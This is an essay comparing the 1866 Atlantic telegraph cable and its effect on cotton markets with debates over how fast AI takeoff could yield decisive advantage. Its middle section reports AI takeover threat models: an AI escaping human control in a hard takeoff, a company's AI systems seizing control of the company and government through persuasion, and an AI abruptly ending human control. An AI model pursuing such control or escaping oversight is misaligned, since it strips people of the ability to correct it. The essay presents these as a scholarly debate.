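# How quickly a capability jump turns into economic advantage: the Atlantic telegraph and AI takeoff

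## The Atlantic cable of 1866 and what counts as a capability jump

On 27 July 1866 the steamship Great Eastern landed a telegraph cable from Ireland at Heart's Content, Newfoundland. News that had taken about ten days to cross the Atlantic by ship now took about one. Newspapers on both shores printed prices every working day, so economists can still study how merchants used the faster news.

That record bears on a dispute among researchers who expect artificial intelligence to improve abruptly at some point. They disagree about whether the first company or country to get there would pull away from everyone else. The cable is an older example of a capability jump, a sudden improvement in what a technology can do, far above its earlier trend. It is also one of the few jumps for which people have tried to measure both the size and the consequences.

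### Five expeditions

In the 1850s even urgent news from England took about ten days to reach New York. A ship could save a day or two by stopping at Halifax, Nova Scotia, and sending its messages on by land telegraph, and businesses and news agencies paid well for that head start, according to Bruce Hunt's *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*. Cyrus Field, a New York paper merchant who knew almost nothing about telegraphy, wanted to eliminate the delay with a cable nearly 2,000 miles long, more than six times the length of any laid before. He and his partners founded the Atlantic Telegraph Company in 1856 and promised investors a yearly return above 40 per cent. Liverpool merchants, many of them in the cotton trade, were especially eager to buy shares. One broker, looking at a sample of the cable, called it "the thing to tell the price of cotton".

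The first expedition, in August 1857, ended when a workman failed to ease a brake in time and the cable snapped. On the second, in June 1858, a storm nearly capsized one of the ships, and the cable then broke three times. The company's chairman wanted to sell what was left and wind up the business, but Field talked the board into one more try. Two ships joined their halves of the cable in mid-ocean, and on 5 August 1858 they reached Ireland and Newfoundland with the line intact. The company's shares rose from £340 to over £900 overnight.

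The first readable words from Newfoundland, "Repeat, please," arrived after another five days. Wildman Whitehouse, the surgeon who ran the company's electrical department, had designed receivers that never worked properly on the full cable. The Irish station instead used an extremely sensitive current detector built by the Glasgow physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. Whitehouse had also been sending pulses of probably thousands of volts through a cable whose insulation was already faulty. The signals faded, and after 1 September only stray words got through. According to *Cabot Strait Cable and 1857-58 Atlantic Cables*, the cable carried 732 messages before it failed for good on 20 October.

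Raising money for another attempt took years. On the fourth expedition, in 1865, the Great Eastern had laid 1,062 miles when the cable snapped and the end sank (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The same ship laid a working cable a year later, on the fifth expedition. By then few people expected success, and some suspected that the 1858 connection had been a hoax. According to *The Great Telegraph Breakthrough of 1866* (Fessenden 2018), the first messages over the new line included a note from Queen Victoria, news of a Prussian victory over Austria, and cotton prices.

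In *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, the economist Claudia Steinwender (2018) used newspapers to measure the information lag, which is the age in days of the newest news one market has about another, on each working day in the year before and the year after the cable. The lag averaged 10.03 days before the cable, when steamers took 7 to 15 days depending on the weather, and 1.31 days after it. It was still more than a day because clerks at several intermediate posts between Britain and New York had to take down each message and send it on again.

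### How big was the jump?

The best-known measurement is in *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* (2020), a case study by AI Impacts, a research group that uses the history of technology to reason about AI. It tracks the average speed of the fastest way to send a 140-character message across the Atlantic at each date. On that measure, the 1858 cable was a jump of 2,085 years of progress and the 1866 cable a jump of 1,335 years.

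A "year" here is a year of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a made-up example in which a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new device now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that actually passed leaves a jump of 95 years. The group calls a jump of more than ten years a discontinuity and one of more than a hundred years a large discontinuity.

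The fastest ships averaged about 11 knots in 1841 and about 14 in 1856, a gain of roughly a fifth of a knot per year. The 1858 cable carried a short message at the equivalent of about 455 knots. At the ships' earlier rate of improvement, they would have needed more than two thousand years to gain that much speed. The score therefore depends as much on how slow the old trend was as on how good the new technology was, and it should not be read as a prediction that, without the cable, messages would have taken until 3943 to travel that fast.

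The 1866 cable was the larger proportional improvement. It reached about 35,000 knots, some 78 times the speed of the 1858 cable, which was itself about 32 times as fast as a ship. The 1866 cable gets the lower score because the past trend by then included the 1858 cable, and so rose by about 26 knots a year instead of a fifth of a knot.

The choice of curve matters even more. The researchers decide by eye whether a trend is linear (the same amount added each year) or exponential (the same percentage). The scores of 2,085 years for 1858 and 1,335 for 1866 assume linear trends. If ship speeds were instead growing by about 1.7 per cent a year, which fits the same two points, the 1858 jump would shrink to roughly 200 years and the 1866 jump to about 12, barely over the threshold. Grace, who led the write-up of the wider project, found the same problem with the size of the Great Eastern, which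 was about 400 years ahead of the trend on the usual assumptions and 11 to 13 years ahead on a more steeply rising curve. The multiples depend less on this choice than the years do, because a 78-fold gain in eight years is large whichever curve is fitted to the earlier data.

The speeds are also uncertain, because AI Impacts took them from various online sources and warns that it has not vetted them thoroughly. The 1858 speed seems to depend on one anecdote, that the Queen's 99-word greeting to the American president took over sixteen hours to send. At that pace a 140-character message would take about four hours, which matches the figure of 455 knots. But Hunt found that the time spent sending the greeting was far less than sixteen hours. Whitehouse had sent a crew to haul up the harbour end of the cable and look for a fault, and their work interrupted the transmission. Correcting for this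 would make the 1858 jump larger and the 1866 one smaller.

Whether a jump appears also depends partly on the metric. Transatlantic speed leaves out land systems such as semaphore towers, and AI Impacts expected such a narrow measure to make a jump more likely. It also calls its 140-character limit somewhat arbitrary. The limit matters a good deal for 1858, because at the sixteen-hour rate, Grace calculates, a ship would have delivered any message longer than about 1,400 words sooner than the cable. When her group looked at how much information communication media could carry and how far, it found smooth progress.

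This fits a pattern across the 37 trends in the project. Measures of a single product feature, such as the height of a building, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all the others. The three measures meant to capture value after costs had none, though Grace cautions that those were also the hardest to measure. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these rates don't describe technology in general.

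Message speed rose about 2,500-fold from the fastest ships to the 1866 cable, but the information lag merchants faced, as measured by Steinwender, fell less than eightfold because the relays on land were now the slow part. That reduction was still enough to change how people traded, but a forecast of the effect on markets based on the cable's speed would have started from a number hundreds of times too big.

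### What the 1858 cable was good for

In AI Impacts' scoring, the larger of the two jumps therefore came from a cable that worked intermittently for a few weeks and that Steinwender describes as too slow for commercial purposes. Its insulation was failing from the start, its operators were improvising their equipment, and for days the two ends could not read each other's signals.

The 1858 cable did save money once. The British government had ordered two regiments in Canada to sail and help put down the Indian Rebellion, then found that it no longer needed them. Two messages on 31 August cancelled the order before the troops left. By Hunt's account this saved about £50,000, about a seventh of the £350,000 the company had first raised. The cable did nothing for the Liverpool cotton men who had bought shares, since no merchant could plan a season's business around a line that might not deliver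 a message on a given day.

A usable capability is one that people can count on, at a speed and price that suit their work. It took eight years to get from the 1858 cable to a usable one. Much of the progress in between came from agreeing on ways to measure electrical resistance, testing copper and insulation, and working out how to locate a fault on the seabed. This progress would not show up on a chart of message speed until the next cable started working.

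### Old news and the price of cotton

Nine days mattered so much to a cotton broker because cotton prices in New York and Liverpool were linked. If cotton costs 12 pence a pound in New York and shipping it to Liverpool costs another penny, including freight, insurance and fees, it should sell for 13 pence in Liverpool. This follows from the law of one price, the rule that the same good should cost the same in two places once transport and other trading costs are counted.

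A steamer docks in New York with a Liverpool newspaper listing cotton at 15 pence a pound. The merchant buys 10,000 pounds of cotton and ships it to Liverpool, expecting to clear 2 pence on each pound, or about £83. This is arbitrage, which means buying a good where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. When many merchants do this, their buying raises the price in New York and their selling lowers it in Liverpool, so the gap shrinks towards the one penny a pound that transport costs. The more closely the two prices move together, the better integrated the markets are.

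But the newspaper is ten days old. The day after it went to press, word of a war on the Continent frightened the textile mills and the Liverpool price dropped to 12. Our merchant has paid 13 for every pound he lands, so he loses about £42. With a one-day lag he would have seen the lower price and kept his money. If Liverpool had instead been short of cotton and the price had risen sharply, a New York merchant reading old news would also have made a mistake. He would have shipped too little, and mills would have stood idle for lack of cotton that was sitting in an American warehouse. Economists call this kind of waste a deadweight loss, because nobody else receives the gains that the mills and the sellers miss.

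Even with yesterday's Liverpool price from the cable, a merchant still had to guess what the price would be when his cotton arrived by ship. But he had a much better basis for that guess, and Steinwender used data on cotton prices and exports to measure the difference.

### Four steps

The history of the cable suggests dividing the path from having a technology first to winning into four steps. Arguments about sudden technological leads often treat it as one.

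1. The capability exists. A signal crossed the Atlantic in August 1858.
2. People use it. Regular commercial traffic began only at the end of July 1866.
3. The use creates value, for example when cotton goes to Liverpool in the weeks when the mills want it most.
4. Someone keeps enough of that value to dominate everyone else.

Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. The Great Eastern passed the second step by sailing for years as a passenger ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money until its owners sold it and it began laying cable. Success at the third step doesn't settle the fourth. A cable company can keep much of the gain by charging a high tariff, or competition can pass the gain on to merchants, mills and farmers, and anyone who could pay the tariff could send a message.

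The dispute about AI is mostly over the fourth step, and over whether AI might go through the first three too quickly for rivals to respond. A record score on an AI benchmark is evidence only about the first step, much as the 2,085 years are for the cable. The next sections examine these steps, starting with what different writers think would have to happen for a sudden lead in AI to become decisive.

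## Three views of what a sudden AI lead is worth

Eight years passed between the first signal across the Atlantic and a cable that merchants could rely on. People who expect a sudden lead in artificial intelligence disagree about whether a similar delay would protect the rest of the world, and about what the leader would have at the end of it. Some think the leader could become more powerful than everyone else combined. Others expect large, rapid gains that rivals soon share. A third group expects AI to matter about as much as electricity did and to take about as long. These views overlap. Most of the people discussed below have conceded something to another view, and one has publicly withdrawn his main argument.

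### A lead that nobody can answer

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, asked in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) whether a single AI project might dictate the future. He coined the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead, in technology and other respects, big enough to allow "complete world domination". Whoever had such a lead might choose not to use it. If they did use it, they could set up a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making agency at the top of the world, strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

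Grace (2014) summarised Bostrom's argument for a reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. Leading projects in past technology races were usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. Whether such a lead is enough to win depends on how quickly AI improves once it takes off. If AI capability doubles every two years, a project with a six-month lead is about 1.2 times as capable as its pursuer. If capability doubles every month, the same project is 64 times as capable. "Capable" has no natural unit, so these multiples only illustrate the logic. Bostrom added that if the takeoff accelerates, the front-runner may win even when the runner-up's own takeoff has already begun.

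Besides speed, he considered how easily ideas spread, whether governments regulate or seize the gains, and whether staying ahead gets easier once the lead is large. He thought a small team might gain a decisive advantage if most of the necessary insights were already public and only the last few were missing. He also expected an AI to be more likely than a human group to press such an advantage, because human leaders worry about disloyal subordinates and losing what they already have, and an AI might have neither worry.

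In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader cited the American monopoly on atomic bombs in 1945 as an advantage that its holder declined to use. Another answered that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that destroying a few of its cities might not have stopped it. If that is right, even a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon fell short of Bostrom's definition.

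Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had been making a more extreme version of the case since before Bostrom's book. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability", with "fast" meaning weeks or hours, after which one AI could produce in a short time what would take humans decades. He debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. In it, Yudkowsky described three possible technological landscapes. The landscape might be smooth enough that nobody can take everything, even if everyone keeps secrets. It might be steep, so that a participant who keeps secrets pulls ahead by compounding its gains, while sharing would keep everyone roughly level. Or it might contain cliffs, where one more discovery lets a participant take over the world regardless of what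 everybody had already shared. He thought molecular manufacturing was probably a steep technology and that AI had cliffs.

A lead might also become decisive without an abrupt jump in capability. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, separated Bostrom's concept of decisive strategic advantage from that of a hard takeoff, in which an AI quickly becomes superhumanly intelligent and escapes human control. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a fuller argument in August 2019. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many competing projects and no abrupt jump. He still gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one project or one AI would become able to take over the world.

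Kokotajlo thought, based on military history, that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have defeated the entire world of 30 years before. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. An advantage is always relative to its time, and EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough now. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives a more recent example of a technological lead. In 1991 Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years beat it in a ground war of 100 hours, losing 292 dead. Defeating one army is far from world domination, but it suggests that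 a lead of a few decades can outweigh numbers.

If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, Kokotajlo continued, 30 years of it would take between four months and three years, and technology projects often have leads of that length. A project could keep its lead without out-inventing the rest of the world, because it could use everyone's published ideas as well as its own unpublished ones. It would only need more unpublished ideas than any rival had. He doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research, since the people and institutions involved would be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

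A few months later he found a mistake in his argument, which measured the lead in ideas at one point and in years at another. If the world produces 100 useful ideas a year and a company has 300 that nobody else has, the company is three years ahead. If everyone then speeds up tenfold, to 1,000 ideas a year, those 300 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months, and the company needs 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo's military examples required a lead of about 30 years of ordinary progress, and speeding everyone up does not turn three years of ordinary progress into 30. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

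He stood by the rest. He still thought that leads of that size would be enough, if someone had one, and that a company doing about 30 per cent of the important research at the start might get there. He imagined the company gaining control of the American government through lobbying and AI-assisted persuasion rather than by fighting it, possibly after its own AI systems had gained control of the company. He also shifted his main forecasting focus from world domination to points of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome. These might come well before anyone could win a war.

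In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively describes a way to do this without aggression. In recent history countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and if two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays the same multiple of the smaller. Davidson expects this to change after AGI, by which he means AI that can do both the mental and the physical work of people. Output could then buy more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to buy still more of them. The bigger an economy got, the faster it would grow.

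He represents this with the formula Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t), where Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years, and k sets how strongly size increases growth. The growth rate at any moment equals k times current output. If two countries start with outputs of 100 and 50, and k is 0.0002 a year, the larger starts out growing at 2 per cent a year and the smaller at 1 per cent.

| Years | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
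|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 20 | 167 | 63 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 500 | 83 | 6 |
| 49 | 5,000 | 98 | 51 |

After 40 years a twofold lead has become sixfold. If both countries had grown at a steady 2 per cent, they would have reached about 221 and 110, and the lead would still be twofold. The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so it must stop being realistic some time before then. RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that reinforces itself in this way until a rival can no longer restore balance.

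Davidson then went through the objections, starting with trade. Countries that trade freely grow more or less as one economy, so the size of the whole bloc matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the formula starts with 25 for the United States and 75 for the rest of the world, with the same k for both, the American share falls from 25 per cent to 14 after 40 years. A country therefore has to begin this kind of growth with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

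He considers that plausible for a country that leads in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from one to three now to eight to three, the United States would have about 70 per cent of world output. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. A leader that cut off trade would have to rediscover how to make things it now imports, such as advanced chips. But even if a sudden break cut everybody's output to a third, a country that started above half would still be above half, and if economies were doubling every year it might soon recover the loss.

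The objection that did trouble Davidson was diffusion, the spread of a technology to rivals by purchase, copying or independent invention, which the formula leaves out. If the smaller country in the table could copy everything and match the leader's growth rate each year, it would have 250 after 40 years instead of 83, and the lead would never grow. Davidson pointed out that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph of performance against computing effort, made similar systems much easier for others to build, and that nobody could realistically stop rivals from getting a few robots and taking them apart. American companies would also want to sell abroad. He imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States.

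Davidson concluded that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it held more than half of world output and made a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. A group that had seized power in a coup might do that, or an American-led bloc that extended today's export controls on AI chips. He was "pretty unsure" whether diffusion would prevent a country from outgrowing the rest. He also argued that a temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

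Davidson also asked whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world if it started with $1 trillion of factories and equipment against everyone else's $400 trillion and had nine months before rivals matched its AI. The company would have to double its physical capital every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion, so he thought it would probably fail. He later raised his estimate of the company's chances, writing that the right starting point was the much stronger AI that might exist after a burst of automated software research.

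### Gains that rivals compete away

Hanson's case against Yudkowsky began with UberTool, an imaginary company that makes tools for making better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge with costs so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work. He named Douglas Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying it. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could speed up their own improvement. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked text to a thousand professionals in San Francisco. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team broke up.

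Engelbart never planned to take over the world, and Hanson didn't think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea. Hanson argued that tools become useful through thousands of small improvements, made by a large community of builders and users that no small team can replace. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better software made the team somewhat more productive but did not change the researchers' brains, whereas an AI might rewrite its own.

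Hanson also listed factors that determine whether the best competitor in a field is much better than the rest or only slightly better. The gap is wider when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when each win makes the next one easier. It is narrower when information leaks, when competitors share standards, or when they need to buy inputs from one another, since a firm's suppliers profit when it does. Some early innovations did produce total winners. Our form of life, for example, seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. Farming and industry spread their gains much more evenly, which Hanson attributes to information having become much leakier by then. Yudkowsky accepted every item on the list and added some of his own, chiefly how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement.

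This reflected a more general complaint that Hanson made in an essay he first drafted in 1999. He wrote that people who imagine the future keep picturing self-sufficient units, such as space colonies and factories that make everything, because humans evolved in small tribes that did live that way. Modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour. An isolated group may well become more capable, but so do groups that trade, and they stay far ahead of it. A small team that takes over the world would need an area of technology that is both extremely powerful and able to advance without outside help, and Hanson thought such areas were rare.

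Hanson did allow for an exception. He expected the largest disruption to come from brain emulations, computer copies of human minds that can do human work. If the computers to run them were already far cheaper than human wages when one group made the last necessary breakthrough, he wrote, that group could gain enormous wealth. He also thought that a fight for total victory could start just because people expected one, and that governments tend to overestimate the benefit of getting to a technology first. He was still defending his general position in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, which his opponent intended as the follow-up to their 2008 debate.

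Readers have since tried to judge whose predictions in the original debate held up. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* singles out the importance of computing power as the surprise for Yudkowsky's way of thinking. If progress depends on buying more chips, and not just on one clever insight, a basement team has less chance of a runaway lead and a rich company may have more. But most of the questions Yudkowsky and Hanson debated concern a period of rapid self-improvement that had not yet happened when readers made these judgments.

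Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put numbers on the argument in a guest note to Grace's 2014 summary. He argued that a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. A team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to compete with everyone else. Even then it would only match an economy of $10 trillion, roughly an eighth of world output at the time. One reader objected that the team would have to beat only the world's armies, not the whole economy, or might steal wealth faster than others could create it. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm plunder theirs.

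Groups with a new technology also usually have good reason to sell it. Grace gives the example of writing. Its inventor might reasonably have seen it as a tool for speeding up all further invention, but would have gained little by keeping it secret, since writing is most useful when other people can read. By the same reasoning, a powerful AI would not necessarily make its owner equally powerful. Copies of one system could do more than all human workers and still give nobody a decisive advantage, if thousands of customers controlled them for their own purposes.

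Christiano questioned in a 2018 essay whether a sudden jump would happen, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through the essay's core line by line. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because it is easier. The slightly worse AI will be almost as useful, so people will already be using it, and it will be changing the economy and the military balance. When the best system arrives, its owner will face rivals with systems nearly as good. Christiano called this a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it doubles in any single year. At 3 per cent growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, which is faster than the world economy has ever grown.

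Yudkowsky accepted that some inferior predecessor always exists but denied that it must matter much. He pointed out that chimpanzees share most of our biological machinery but have nowhere near a tenth of our effect on the planet, and that the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction had a predecessor an hour earlier that didn't quite manage it. Christiano replied that evolution never tried to make chimpanzees useful to an economy, while companies would try to make every version of an AI useful. He had conceded that nuclear weapons were a real exception to his pattern. Yudkowsky also doubted Christiano's four-year doubling because regulators and institutions stand between a useful invention and its use. He expected world output to keep growing at around 5 per cent until an AI crossed some threshold and abruptly ended human control.

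Christiano also replied to Kokotajlo that a project that hoards its ideas still needs chips, energy and data from the rest of the economy, and has to sell something valuable to get them. He argued that projects that trade would grow much faster than one that used its inventions only in-house. Another reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested that a project could keep its ideas secret and still sell access to its AI, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo liked the idea, and added that a government could tax a booming AI industry and put the money into one secret project.

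Christiano has come to agree with Kokotajlo that a major power, as opposed to a company, could plausibly pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that the time this takes would shrink as growth accelerated. In 2023 he proposed revenue as a test. He expected general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth explodes, whereas a sudden takeoff could follow almost any amount of revenue, so every tenfold rise should count against a sudden takeoff. He also said that, because of recent progress, he now put the chance that scaling up existing methods would soon transform the economy at 50 per cent, up from 25. A critic replied that a theory about a future kind of AI implies nothing about what the present kind will earn, so rising revenue can't refute it. The two were partly talking past each other, but the critic's position does require today's systems to stall before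 they transform the economy, and revenue can test that.

### Gains that take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economy to absorb AI much more gradually. They use "normal" to mean on the scale of electricity or the internet. They offer the phrase as a description of current AI, a forecast for the foreseeable future and advice about how to treat it. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species with its own aims.

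Their forecast rests on the gap between inventing a method and changing how people work. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a talk to the World Bank, illustrates this with language models. The model is a new capability, a code editor built on it is a product, and someone who uses the editor to make a simple app is an early adopter. Adaptation comes last, when people change their habits and organisations to suit the technology. A test score measures the model and is little guide to the product. Passing a bar exam does not show that a system can run a client's case, because much of that work is nothing like an exam question.

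The standard historical example is the electric motor. American factories got little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Owners who simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. They had to rearrange the whole building around many small motors and train their workers and managers differently. Economists call this a complementary change, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will need many of them. There is a limit to how fast people, firms and laws can adjust, and they will adjust most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that an AI could avoid these delays by improving itself in a laboratory, because much of the knowledge needed for useful work comes from trying things in the world, where experiments take time and errors cost money.

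A faster model therefore doesn't refute them. Many people became newly interested in the essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the two objected to this, asking how solid anyone's evidence could be if one product update could change it. Their forecast had always been about the speed of adoption, and they did not revise it in the guide.

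Narayanan and Kapoor have made some forecasts that a stronger model could refute, including that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic singled out both predictions as ones that events would falsify, but granted that Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Another reader, in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, took Narayanan to expect AI to improve steadily over a few decades until it could replace people in much of what they do, and wondered why anybody would call that normal. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson still treated the matter as unsettled, and in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* he made it the basic question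 behind the whole argument about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Yudkowsky about most things, but all three expect regulation and institutional habit to keep early AI systems from transforming the economy quickly. Yudkowsky does not find this slow adoption reassuring, because he thinks a later system will not need anyone's permission.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University and author of *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), has applied a similar idea to nations. In an interview, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), he said that the leaders in past industrial revolutions were the countries that spread general-purpose technologies, which have uses in almost every industry, across their whole economies. They did not necessarily monopolise the newest inventions. His main cases are Britain, the United States, Germany and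 Japan, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States overtook Britain because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could put machine tools to work in one industry after another. In the 1980s Japan excelled in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American firms adopted computers more widely.

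Ding therefore looks at training and institutions more than at who has the best model. According to ChinaTalk's summary, he wrote in 2023 that China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts imply. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (December 2024), he called China a fast follower in AI and said the belief that it was about to overtake the United States was an illusion. China has progressed since then, but in early 2026 he still told the *South China Morning Post* that a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades would decide the contest. Climateer Investing reposted the interview as *China vs. USA* (2026).

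Ding, who studies the rise and fall of great powers, accepts that technology can shift the balance between them. Davidson also uses Britain as an example. Its share of world output rose eightfold, which is his reason for thinking a leader in AI could produce more than half of the world's output. If Ding is right about how Britain did it, a country could gain that much only by getting AI into workshops and offices everywhere, which takes decades and gives other countries time to copy.

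### Four questions on which they part

The first disagreement is about how soon value appears. Christiano expects AI to change the economy enormously before anyone has a system that could dominate the world. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long wait while people and firms adjust, and Yudkowsky expects little change until it is too late. A lead of a few months is worth a lot if customers can use a new system the day it comes out. If they need ten years to reorganise around it, rivals have that time to catch up, though the leader could still benefit sooner if it can use the system in its own laboratory.

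Who keeps the value depends at least as much on the number of sellers and on governments as on the power of the technology. In Davidson's example of robots in Germany, a single American company selling the AI can charge nearly everything the German factories gain, but if several compete, the price falls and the factories keep most of it. Governments might also tax the winner, break it up or nationalise it.

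Rivals may be able to use a capability without being able to make it. A Liverpool merchant who could afford a telegram didn't need to know how to lay a cable, and a firm that rents an AI model gets most of the benefit. But the model's owner can cut the firm off or keep the best version for itself. A country that has trained its own model doesn't face that risk. Hanson and Christiano expect leaks, copying and the profits from selling to spread the capability. Kokotajlo and Davidson think a determined leader might hold these back for a while, though the two have argued about whether copying would speed up along with invention.

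The last question is whether using the capability widens the lead. The formula turns a twofold lead into a sixfold one only because higher output speeds up growth and the leader's growth does nothing for anyone else. Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture the same feedback loop in an AI that does AI research. Hanson doubts that such a loop can run inside one organisation for long, because it needs too much from outside. Kokotajlo's withdrawn argument adds the stricter condition that AI research must go faster for the leader than for everyone who can buy or copy the leader's tools. A loop that speeds up the whole field leaves the leader no further ahead in ideas, and its lead measured in time shrinks.

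## Cotton prices and exports before and after the cable

The best evidence on how quickly faster news created value comes from raw cotton, which made up more than half of American exports in the 1860s. Steinwender chose cotton because newspapers in Britain and the United States printed the price of the same quality every working day, and she found no other good with such records. Wheat prices, which economists often study, can't isolate the effect of the cable because the United States stopped exporting wheat to Britain for several years around 1866.

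### Two years of newspapers

Her data cover 604 working days, from 29 July 1865 to 27 July 1867, or about a year before and a year after the cable. She took New York prices from the *New York Times* and Liverpool prices from the *Liverpool Mercury*, and converted dollars into pence at each day's exchange rate. The exchanges in both cities sorted American cotton into the same seven grades, and she used the "middling" grade throughout, because otherwise a price gap might just reflect better cotton in one city. According to *Examining the Role of a Private-Order Institution in Global Trade* (2021), the Liverpool Cotton Brokers' Association introduced standards and contract rules to the city's cotton market during the nineteenth century.

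The *New York Times* also listed how many bales left for Liverpool each day, what the freight cost, and how much cotton had come in from the farms. Both newspapers recorded which ship or telegram had brought the latest foreign prices and the date of those prices. Steinwender therefore knows the newest Liverpool price that a New York merchant could have seen on any given day. The exchanges displayed this news in their newsrooms at no charge to individual merchants, so it was not limited to a few firms.

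*The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (2018) describes an episode from 1865. On 30 September demand from the cotton mills jumped, and at about the same time it emerged that Lancashire held less cotton than people had thought. The Liverpool price rose from 21.5 to 24 pence a pound in two days. New York did not react, because nobody there knew. Steamers that docked on 2 and 4 October carried prices from before the jump. When the news arrived on 9 October, New York's price rose at once, and the *New York Times* reported an "unusually large quantity" of exports. For nine days the mills had been bidding for cotton that New York was selling at the old price, and the cotton that merchants then bought still had to cross the ocean.

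### What changed

| | Year before the cable | Year after the cable | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information lag (days) | 10.03 | 1.31 | −87% |
| Liverpool price (pence a pound) | 18.11 | 13.16 | −27% |
| New York price (pence a pound) | 15.55 | 11.51 | −26% |
| Price gap (pence a pound) | 2.56 | 1.65 | −35% |
| Variance of the gap | 3.36 | 0.25 | −93% |
| Exports, New York to Liverpool (bales a day) | 460 | 632 | +37% |

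The variance is the average squared distance of the daily gap from its mean for that year, so its square root gives a typical distance in pence. That distance was about 1.8 pence in the first year and about half a penny in the second. Before the cable, Liverpool cotton was sometimes 10 pence more expensive than New York cotton and sometimes cheaper. A merchant who could not tell which to expect might make a large profit on one cargo and lose it on the next.

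The variance of daily exports more than doubled after the cable, as merchants began shipping a lot of cotton when demand in Liverpool was high and little when it was low. Prices became steadier because shipments responded more to demand.

### The first weeks

Steinwender (2014) notes in *Information Frictions and the Law of One Price*, an earlier and longer version of the study, that newspapers were already printing cotton prices from across the Atlantic on the first working day after 28 July 1866. In the first few months the line sometimes broke down and the lag rose to as much as six days, but engineers usually restored it quickly. By early September crews had also recovered and repaired the cable lost in 1865, so there were two working cables.

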